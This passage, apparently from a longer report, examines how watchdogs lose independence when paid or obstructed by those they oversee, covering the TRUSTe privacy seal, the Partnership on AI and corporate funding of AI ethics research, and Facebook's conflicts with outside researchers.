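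But GAO also depends on Congress for most of its money. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that proposed cuts put an estimated 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could end its technology assessments. Cuts on that scale did not happen. GAO's fiscal 2027 request would pay for 3,210 staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, and it still lists emerging science and technology among its priorities.

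On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, together with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Research Service. These requirements address the old complaints about slowness and duplication. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that Congress had only about two months left to pass the bill, and that similar bills had failed to advance in earlier years. The bill specified no funding for the office.

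## TRUSTe: a privacy certifier paid by the websites it certified

TRUSTe was an American certifier that licensed websites to display a privacy seal. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed because its only funder stopped paying, TRUSTe had more than two thousand paying websites by 2007. Fran Maier, who joined as its head in 2001, said in Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) that it had always brought in more cash than it spent. But TRUSTe was paid by the websites it judged, an arrangement called payment by the evaluated party.

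### An experiment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose grant had kept CPSR open in 1990, launched the project as eTRUST in July 1996 with a group of internet companies. CommerceNet, a trade association for online commerce, became its partner that October. As EFF (1996) announced, a December pilot offered up to 100 websites a choice of three labels. One meant that the site collected no data on visitors, another that it collected data only for its own use, and the third that it passed data to specified outsiders with the visitor's consent. The large accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG were helping to design the reviews and spot audits.

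TRUSTe, which incorporated as a non-profit in June 1997, replaced the three labels with a single seal. According to Slashdot's *TRUSTe Decides Its Own Fate Today*, a critical article from November 1999, no site wanted to display the unflattering label, and the icons looked too similar. The new seal meant that a site had a privacy policy and, as far as TRUSTe knew, had not broken it. A site that sold its visitors' addresses could qualify if its policy disclosed the practice, and few visitors read the policies.

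To get a TRUSTe seal, a site posted a policy, certified its own practices, signed a licence, paid a yearly fee and agreed to answer complaints. From December 1998 the licence also set standards for notice, choice, access and security. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress, describes how TRUSTe checked its licensees. TRUSTe planted traceable entries in their databases to see whether they honoured removal requests, and it could send in outside auditors if it suspected a breach. CPSR never had this kind of access to the systems it criticised.

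The FTC, which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, decided in 1998 not to ask Congress for a general online privacy law while industry tried to regulate itself. In its 1999 report, it called seal programmes an encouraging development but warned that they covered only a handful of sites. TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees by then.

Large companies also paid TRUSTe as sponsors. Slashdot put Microsoft's contribution at $100,000 a year. In March 1999 it emerged that Microsoft's software had been embedding an identifying number in users' documents. TRUSTe said that this compromised privacy, but cleared the company because the practice did not involve its website. This was a defensible reading of the licence, which covered only websites, but Slashdot pointed out that Microsoft's privacy page, which displayed the seal, also discussed software registration. Galexia's *Trustmark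 Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) reports that TRUSTe failed to act in several prominent cases involving Microsoft and AOL, its biggest sponsors.

EFF lost faith in TRUSTe within about two years. In October 1999 it told the FTC that protecting privacy would take legislation. Soon afterwards Stanton McCandlish, its communications coordinator, wrote that TRUSTe had been an experiment and was "in many ways a failure", in a message archived as *EFF's McCandlish on TRUSTe's RealFnord dodge* (1999). His personal explanation was that rules strict enough for consumers to care about would scare away almost every commercial site, while rules that industry would widely accept would do little for consumers.

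### Why the client's money weakens the certifier

A certifier that refuses or expels a client loses that client's fee and any later renewal fees. If it wrongly grants a seal, it collects the fee, and the harm falls on the website's visitors, who may never connect it with the seal. Careful checks also cost money, and a client that dislikes them can find a more lenient competitor or do without a seal. A laboratory that tests kettles for their manufacturer has the same incentive, as does an evaluator that tests an AI model for its developer.

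All of this can happen without a dishonest employee if the certifier settles doubtful cases in the client's favour. TRUSTe (2006) wrote that, as an accreditation programme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

The mix of applicants makes the problem worse. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, but an unknown site that resells e-mail addresses may gain thousands of sign-ups. This is adverse selection, in which an offer tends to attract the people or firms with the most to hide because outsiders cannot see quality. The economist George Akerlof made the idea famous in 1970 with an article on the market for used cars.

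Suppose that 950 of 1,000 websites are honest and 50 misuse data. A hypothetical certifier charges $2,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's average of roughly $1,800 per site, calculated from the seal revenue and site count in its fact sheet (TRUSTe, 2007). Ten percent of the honest sites apply (95), as do 40 percent of the dishonest ones (20). A proper check costs $500 per applicant.

| | No real check | Check catches 15 of the 20 | Check catches 19 of the 20 |
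|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a seal | 115 | 100 | 96 |
| Dishonest share, with seal | 17.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Dishonest share, without seal | 3.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Income after checks | $230,000 | $142,500 | $134,500 |

With no real check, a site with a seal is five times as likely to be dishonest as one without. A certifier that catches three-quarters of the dishonest applicants loses 38 percent of its income, and visitors still learn nothing from the seal, because one in ten honest sites and one in ten dishonest sites have it. Only the strictest check makes the seal useful. A strict certifier would have to charge each client about $3,000 to earn as much as a lax one, and honest sites would pay that only if visitors could tell the two seals apart.

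*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. Once they all learn, nobody should want to buy it. Until then, the worse sites that join later benefit from the good reputation of the first members, which in TRUSTe's case were companies that wanted an alternative to government regulation.

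### Edelman's comparison

Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this on about half a million of the web's most visited sites. He took TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006 and judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated safety tests. SiteAdvisor typed a new e-mail address into each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It installed downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

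SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4 percent of TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of other sites (13,148 of 528,457). The gap persisted after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members had more complicated sites, with more ways to fail. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was weaker but still statistically significant.

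Edelman also found that the share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy grew from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. This fits the slow-learning theory, but he had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that their present conduct was a fair guide to their past conduct.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious limit of his study is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of e-mails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is plausible, but it means the study is a better test of what consumers got than of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

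TRUSTe objected that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named publicly had left the programme, and that a third had never belonged and was on the list because of a database error. Other such errors could have inflated his figure, but the gap would disappear only if more than half of the 50 untrustworthy sites were mistakes. A TRUSTe representative added in the comments that some companies had left because Edelman had pointed them out. TRUSTe deserves some credit for that, but an outsider had found a problem that its own monitoring had missed or tolerated.

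Edelman's evidence from complaints is less convincing. He counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and reported that TRUSTe had not required a change in response to any of them. By its own count, TRUSTe received 3,257 complaints in 2006 and expelled one company. But nearly half of those complaints concerned passwords or billing, or made no sense, and TRUSTe classed only 13 as violations of a privacy policy.

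### From non-profit to company

TRUSTe's licensing revenue grew from $1 million in 2001 to $5 million in 2006, by Maier's account, but its staff still did most of the work by hand. Competitors were automating, and one could show clients that its security seal increased their sales. Maier decided TRUSTe needed investors to pay for engineers. The board was sceptical, and she says she had to threaten to resign before it agreed. Most clients told her they did not care about TRUSTe's non-profit status. In July 2008 the non-profit transferred its assets to a new for-profit corporation, which raised $10 million from the investment firms Accel and Baseline.

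TRUSTe's problems began before the investors arrived. Edelman's membership data come from two and a half years before the conversion, and the lapses that the FTC later punished began in 2006. Before the conversion, TRUSTe was in the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups, not the one for charities. Its clients had paid it from the start, so the conversion added investors as a second group with a stake in growth but did not change the main incentive.

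### The Federal Trade Commission's case

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, it skipped this review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also concerned a sentence describing TRUSTe as an independent non-profit, which TRUSTe had once required clients to include in their privacy policies. TRUSTe told clients in 2008 that it was no longer a non-profit, but it kept recertifying some that hadn't removed the sentence, in some cases until the autumn of 2013.

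TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $200,000, less than 5 percent of its seal revenue for 2006. The FTC also barred it from misrepresenting its reviews or its corporate status, and required it to report more fully on its certification of children's websites. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in part, because the wording that called TRUSTe a non-profit had been true when TRUSTe supplied it. The FTC made the order final in March 2015.

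TRUSTe (2014) replied that it had missed less than 10 percent of its scheduled reviews, all of them for clients with multi-year agreements. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, added that over 90 percent of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year (Privacy Laws & Business, *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC*, 2014). If those figures are right, the failure looks more like poor administration than favouritism. But it went on for about seven years, perhaps because only the clients could easily notice a missed review, and they had no reason to complain.

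A later case concerned TRUSTe's certification work more directly. The FTC had approved TRUSTe to certify that children's websites complied with federal privacy law. In April 2017 New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan most or all of the children's pages of its 32 customers in this programme for outside tracking software (Hunton 2017). When its scans did find trackers, TRUSTe accepted without checking its clients' assurances that the trackers were lawful, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle.

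### When client-paid certifiers keep their standards

BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, ran a rival privacy seal and also charged its clients, up to $7,000 a year against TRUSTe's $7,999. In Edelman's data, only 3 of its 287 sites (1 percent) were untrustworthy. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and it evaluated them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessments. With so few bad sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the adverse selection found at TRUSTe. Client payment therefore does not always ruin a seal, though it may limit how many sites the seal reaches. BBBOnLine's slow reviews created a backlog, few sites joined, and by 2008 its privacy seal had disappeared, much as McCandlish's argument would predict.

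Three conditions make high standards easier to sustain. The first is liability, because a certifier that must compensate people for a careless approval can lose money on it. TRUSTe's terms instead forbade users to rely on its certifications. The second is accreditation, if the accrediting body inspects the certifier's work and can withdraw its approval. The New York case shows that approving a certifier is not enough. The third is buyers who check for themselves. A supermarket that requires a hygiene certificate from its suppliers and also tests their deliveries will soon notice a worthless certificate. Visitors to a website cannot check in this way, because they cannot see what happens to their e-mail addresses.

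An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives the clearest evidence that such incentives matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors hired and paid by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Over two years, the researchers changed the audit market for some plants to reward accuracy. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and these plants cut their emissions.

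## The Partnership on AI and company-funded AI ethics

The Partnership on AI is an American non-profit in which technology companies, universities and civil society groups draw up guidance on developing and using AI. Like TRUSTe, it took money from companies whose conduct it hoped to improve. But it did not sell a seal or judge individual clients, so it could not lose a fee by giving an unfavourable verdict. It was more exposed to co-optation, in which critics gain seats but little influence. It is a borderline watchdog because companies that make the technology sit on its board.

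### How the companies set it up

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that it would research and recommend best practices and did not intend to lobby governments. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory he co-founded, argued in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that AI's potential impact called for new models of "open collaboration and accountability".

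Apple also became an early funder, and the companies recruited six directors from non-profit groups to join their own six. The bylaws still require equal numbers from each side, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies give to the general budget and cannot reserve their gifts for particular projects. The directors approve the overall strategy and every new partner, but they do not decide what a project concludes. These rules make it hard for a company to rewrite a report, but they do not make companies follow it. The non-profit directors also cannot outvote the company directors if the latter vote together.

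People and organizations could move from one side to the other. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the board in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list him as a director for that year only. They also show that the Partnership raised $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, totaling $7.3 million and using up about half of its reserves. Some of those deficits may simply reflect multi-year grants that it recorded as income at the start.

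By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Its output was mostly guidance, such as templates for documenting AI systems and principles for labelling manipulated media. It also launched a public database of AI failures and helped run a deepfake-detection competition. Its firmest public stand was against PATTERN, a risk-scoring tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used to help decide whom to release early during the pandemic. Because PATTERN was a government tool, the Partnership could oppose it without opposing a member's product.

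### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 with reservations. It wrote at the time that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it said membership had given it useful meetings, conversations it had learned from, and a new forum in which to contribute. But it had joined to influence how companies behaved, and it had not found that the Partnership changed their attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" inside the organisation.

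More meetings would probably not have settled the disagreement the letter described. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Members' views differed too much for a joint document to take that position. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and EFF, also members, were campaigning for bans. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it.

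Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in comments to VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time, that the organisation had run programmes for only two years, and that companies were already making incremental changes. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake competition and some work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved in that work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

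### Recognition and company conduct

The answer to Gamson's first question, whether opponents accepted the challengers, is clearly yes. Civil society groups had half the board and most of the membership, and the companies publicly called them partners. But this kind of acceptance can benefit the companies more than the challengers. Abdalla and Abdalla, whose main study appears below, cite a 2019 report in The Intercept in which people outside the companies concluded that the non-profit members had no power and that their presence served to legitimise the Partnership.

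It is less clear whether company conduct changed. The Partnership on AI says that DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring the workers who label training data, and that Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when releasing a language model in 2022. It also credits conversations among its members with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording the origin of media files. In 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for synthetic media, and Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and others later reported how they had applied it.

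These are real gains for groups that wanted better labelling and documentation, but companies agreed to the changes, reported them themselves and could reverse them, and the main evidence for them is the Partnership's own account. None came close to what Access Now asked for. Amazon and Microsoft did announce temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, but this was during mass protests, and Lyons did not claim credit for it. For Access Now, then, membership ended in co-optation as Gamson defined it. A group with more modest aims could reasonably see its own experience as closer to a full response.

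### Company money in AI ethics research

Large technology companies also fund university researchers who study the harms of AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, as evidence that smoking caused lung cancer reached the public, cigarette companies set up a research committee. By 1986 its successor had spent more than $130 million on research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Those choosing the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, and in a 1990 trial the industry showed jurors a list of the universities it had supported.

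Documents from court cases later exposed the tobacco companies' motives. Nobody has comparable documents from technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies set out to manipulate research. They argue that the money distorts research whatever the donor intends, because academics who need grants will drift towards questions that donors like.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the published records of 267 computer science research faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

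| Faculty group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company money than AI researchers in general. This suggests that companies were paying for AI expertise and that the ethics researchers received some of that money, although it does not make their conflict of interest any smaller. Because the funding of 16 ethics researchers is unknown, the true share with company money could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

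With student funding and past jobs included, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some tie to these companies. A single internship was enough to count, so Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed a past internship at Google, would have counted too. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them. The largest gap is that they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so their figures count the people exposed to influence without showing how many gave way to it.

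There is better evidence from medicine that funding influences research findings. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods are rigorous, partly because companies choose which results to publish. Google made a similar argument in its own defence in 2017, when it dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a rival, had paid the group that wrote it.

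### A paid audit at the FAccT conference

The Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a leading venue for research on algorithmic harm. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) criticised a paper the conference had accepted the year before, in which Northeastern University researchers audited software from Pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university team and set the limits of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

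The audit tested whether the software met an American hiring guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software passed, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". Meeting the guideline does not show that the software picks good employees or treats applicants fairly in other ways.

The authors disclosed the funding and the audit's limits, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that an unpaid team might have reached the same conclusion. They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but can't be checked from one case. Their objection to the word "independent" is much stronger, since the company paid for the audit, decided its scope and helped to write it up.

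In an anonymous survey published in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), some participants warned about giving industry researchers key positions, and one said that some questions are difficult to ask within industrial research.

Companies supplied 71 percent of the conference's $365,000 in sponsorship in 2022, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which the conference commissioned (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). The steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors that year but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. Microsoft gave only $5,000 but listed 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and nine members of the steering committee among its contributions (Microsoft, 2022). A rule about sponsors would barely affect the influence companies gain by employing researchers.

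### What refusing the money would cost

Companies have the data, the computing power and many of the problems that researchers want to study, so researchers who refuse to deal with them may learn less. Pymetrics let its auditors read source code that no outsider could otherwise have seen. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they treat as trade secrets. They want the law to make companies admit unaffiliated researchers, so that nobody has to accept a conflict of interest to get access.

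Barocas and Hildebrandt add practical arguments for sponsorship. It pays for travel grants and keeps fees low for students and civil society groups. Without it, the 2022 conference would have been nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs. Foundation money is not entirely independent of industry either, since many foundations were built on industry fortunes and invest in the same companies. A conference that takes it may also be competing with campaign groups that have no other source of funding. Barocas works for Microsoft Research, and the review states that he has a conflict of interest.

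The need for access is a reason to work with companies on particular systems, sometimes under conditions, but it does not justify letting them pay for a conference, because sponsorship does not give researchers any data. The case for sponsorship depends instead on who could attend without it, and higher fees for industry participants could cover part of the cost of helping others attend.

### Two dismissals at Google

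A company's own researchers have the closest view of its systems, and Google employed some prominent critics, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team together. In 2020, when Google was building large language models, they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the environmental impact of ever larger models and the biases they absorb from their training text.

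Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions, including an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived for internal review a day before its deadline and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an e-mail Gebru had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Members of her team replied that reviewers had often approved papers at equally short notice.

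Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

Mitchell's case is weaker evidence that Google punished criticism, because the breach Google alleged would be a firing offence at many companies. Gebru's case is stronger because both sides agree that the dispute came to a head when managers told her to withdraw a critical paper. Young and colleagues describe this as attempted censorship. That same month, Reuters reported that Google had told its scientists in internal documents to "strike a positive tone" in some research. Gebru's paper still appeared at the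 FAccT conference in March 2021, so Google failed to suppress the criticism, but both leaders of the team that produced it had lost their jobs by then.

### In 2025 and 2026

FAccT has adopted some of the reforms its critics wanted. Meg Young, who led the 2022 critique, has since joined its executive committee, whose members publish their sources of funding. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* pools all sponsors' money, gives them no say over the content, and does not support events that sponsors host for recruitment or brand promotion. It does not include Barocas and Hildebrandt's proposed quotas for each type of funder, or their proposed limit of one fifth of the sponsorship money from any one sponsor.

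The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to Partnership on AI (2025), and that year it had its first surplus since 2018. Companies provided 53 percent of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the rest, according to *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026). The report's list of partners still includes the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. It no longer includes Amnesty International, EFF or Human Rights Watch, which were all members in 2020. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed, but not Anthropic.

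The Partnership on AI's board chair in 2025 came from Apple, and the previous chair, Eric Horvitz, came from Microsoft. In December 2025 the Partnership announced an outside advisory body, the SAIGE Council, to support its "excellence and independence". The Partnership originally planned to stay out of lobbying but has moved well beyond that plan. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and later contributed to the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act.

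In 2026, its tenth year, the Partnership announced a public Progress Hub, where organisations will report their own actions on responsible AI, and an annual report on whether those actions produce results. A working group that includes non-members will guide the report's methods. The report would be the closest the Partnership has come to acting as a watchdog, provided the Partnership is willing to name a partner that has broken a promise.

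## Facebook and the researchers who studied it

The researchers in this section needed Facebook's data, but they did not depend on its money the way TRUSTe depended on its clients' money. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram, held the records of who had seen which posts and advertisements. Researchers tried three ways to get these records, and Facebook could obstruct all three.

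### Three ways to get data

The easiest way to study Facebook was to use tools that the company ran itself. CrowdTangle let journalists, and later academics, follow posts from public pages. The Ad Library lets anyone search an archive of advertisements. Users of these tools see only what Facebook includes. AlgorithmWatch (2021), a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems, reported that almost half of the British advertisements in the Ad Library disappeared a few days before the United Kingdom's general election in December 2019.

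Volunteers could also donate data by installing a browser extension that copied part of what Facebook or Instagram showed them. New York University (NYU) researchers collected political advertisements with an extension called Ad Observer, and AlgorithmWatch collected Instagram feeds the same way. Volunteers are not a random sample of users, so donated data are weak evidence of how common something is. But the data come from people's screens and not from the company, so researchers can use them to check the company's archive.

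Other academics negotiated with Facebook through Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford led. It was founded in 2018 to obtain anonymised company data for independent research. Facebook promised a large dataset on the web links its users shared, and foundations funded the researchers through the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. The data came late, and in August 2019 the Council's president announced that the funders had recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver by 30 September (Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). Facebook missed that deadline, and according to a statement on the Council's website, a year and a half into the venture scholars had received only a "light" version of the dataset, of extremely limited scientific value.

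Social Science One and Facebook carried on after the foundations' one-year term ended. In February 2020 they released the full dataset, which covered 38 million links, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *Scholars Access to 38 million URL Social Media Dataset* (2020). In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, according to Allen and colleagues' addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The Independent reported that this was about half of Facebook's American users and that researchers had worked with the flawed data for two years. Researchers had obtained the data through negotiation, but they had no reliable way to tell whether it was complete.

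| Route | What researchers saw | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-run tools (CrowdTangle, Ad Library) | What Facebook chose to include | Facebook, at any time |
| Donation through an extension (Ad Observer, AlgorithmWatch) | What Facebook showed to volunteers | Volunteers, by uninstalling it; Facebook, only indirectly, through threats or account suspensions |
| Negotiated sharing (Social Science One) | A dataset that Facebook prepared | Facebook, by not delivering; funders, by withdrawing |

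### The dispute over Ad Observer

Laura Edelson, a doctoral student, and Damon McCoy, a computer science professor, ran the NYU project. They published the advertisements on Ad Observatory, a site where local reporters followed political advertising in their states.

Facebook and the researchers disagreed about what the extension collected. The researchers said volunteers shared limited, anonymous information about the political advertisements they saw. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021), Mike Clark, a Facebook product director, said the extension collected usernames, advertisements, links to user profiles and Facebook's explanations of why people were seeing an advertisement. He said it also gathered data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part.

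McCoy replied that these "users" were advertisers, who had consented to making their ads public. That would make the two accounts largely compatible, since an ad can show an advertiser's name and profile link even if the advertiser never installed the extension. Clark gave no example of a private person whose data the extension had exposed. Senator Mark Warner's office wrote to Facebook (2021) that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts.

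Facebook says it warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched. In October, two weeks before the presidential election, it sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down the results they had published. The letter gave them until 30 November, but talks continued past the deadline into the next summer. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer, along with the project's apps and pages.

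According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the two researchers, Edelson had told Facebook hours earlier that they were studying the spread of disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but the company had been demanding an end to the project for ten months, so her disclosure may better explain when Facebook acted than why it did.

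Facebook had good reason to be strict about outsiders collecting data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used information that an academic's app had gathered on millions of people who had never installed it. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. Clark also pointed out that Facebook had offered the NYU team targeting data from the 2020 elections through its own secure research platform, and the team had declined. He called this dataset more comprehensive than theirs. That may be true, but if the team had accepted it in place of the extension, they would have relied on Facebook for the data they used to check Facebook.

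Clark's weakest claim was that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", the privacy settlement that the agency enforces against the company. Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected the suggestion that the order had required Facebook's action in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), noted that Facebook had since acknowledged that the order did not require it, and added that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports Facebook's revised explanation, which was that the extension had broken privacy terms the company had written in response to the order.

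The suspensions were therefore Facebook's own choice, and Levine's letter took away its legal excuse for them. But he also wrote that it was not the FTC's role to settle disputes between Facebook and third parties, and the letter gave the researchers no right to their accounts.

The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, so Facebook could not turn it off, and the researchers told Fortune (2021) that it was still sending them data. But they could no longer use the Ad Library's data or CrowdTangle. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project had also in effect lost access, including people measuring vaccine misinformation. Because the team also used company tools, Facebook could punish them for using donated data by withdrawing those tools.

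### AlgorithmWatch and the end of CrowdTangle

AlgorithmWatch launched its Instagram project in March 2020, and about 1,500 volunteers installed its extension over 14 months. The data suggested that Instagram rewarded pictures showing people's bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their pictures contained no text. Facebook denied both findings and called the methods flawed, but did not list the flaws.

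In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. It said the extension broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection. It also said the project violated European data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, as anyone could check in the published source code. This addresses most of the privacy concern, though the data still reached the server briefly.

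According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved on its terms. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data because it decided it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook denied to the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had threatened a lawsuit. Both accounts may be accurate, since the phrase AlgorithmWatch quoted does not mention a lawsuit. The small watchdog gave up its research anyway, so a company may be able to stop research without suing. AlgorithmWatch went public only after the NYU suspensions, and other groups may have dropped projects quietly.

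Facebook owned CrowdTangle, so it could end the tool without a dispute. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* had already criticised the company for cutting the tool back before Meta closed it in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Twitter, now X, had withdrawn its free research access the year before and had begun suing over data collection.

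### The Meta Content Library

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from its services. According to Meta's *Get access* page, only people affiliated with a qualified academic or research institution can use it. A French secure-data centre reviews the applications, so Meta does not vet applicants alone. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* found that platforms' application forms suit projects with fixed timelines and funding, which may in practice shut out journalists, CrowdTangle's original users. Rejected applicants cannot appeal to an independent body.

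Researchers with access to the library can export only aggregated results from its programming interface, must submit drafts to Meta for review, and must delete data when Meta tells them to. Some work in a secure environment run by the University of Michigan. From 2026, new users of that environment are charged $1,000 to start and $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year, according to ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026).

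Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured what the library leaves out. They set up an Instagram account that viewed mainly political posts during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and recorded every post its Explore feed showed. Then they checked which of those posts a researcher could retrieve. For much of that period the library gave full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 percent of the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. Those thresholds would have excluded 11 percent and 2.5 percent of the posts, respectively. These figures come from one account with one set of interests, so another user's feed might give different results.

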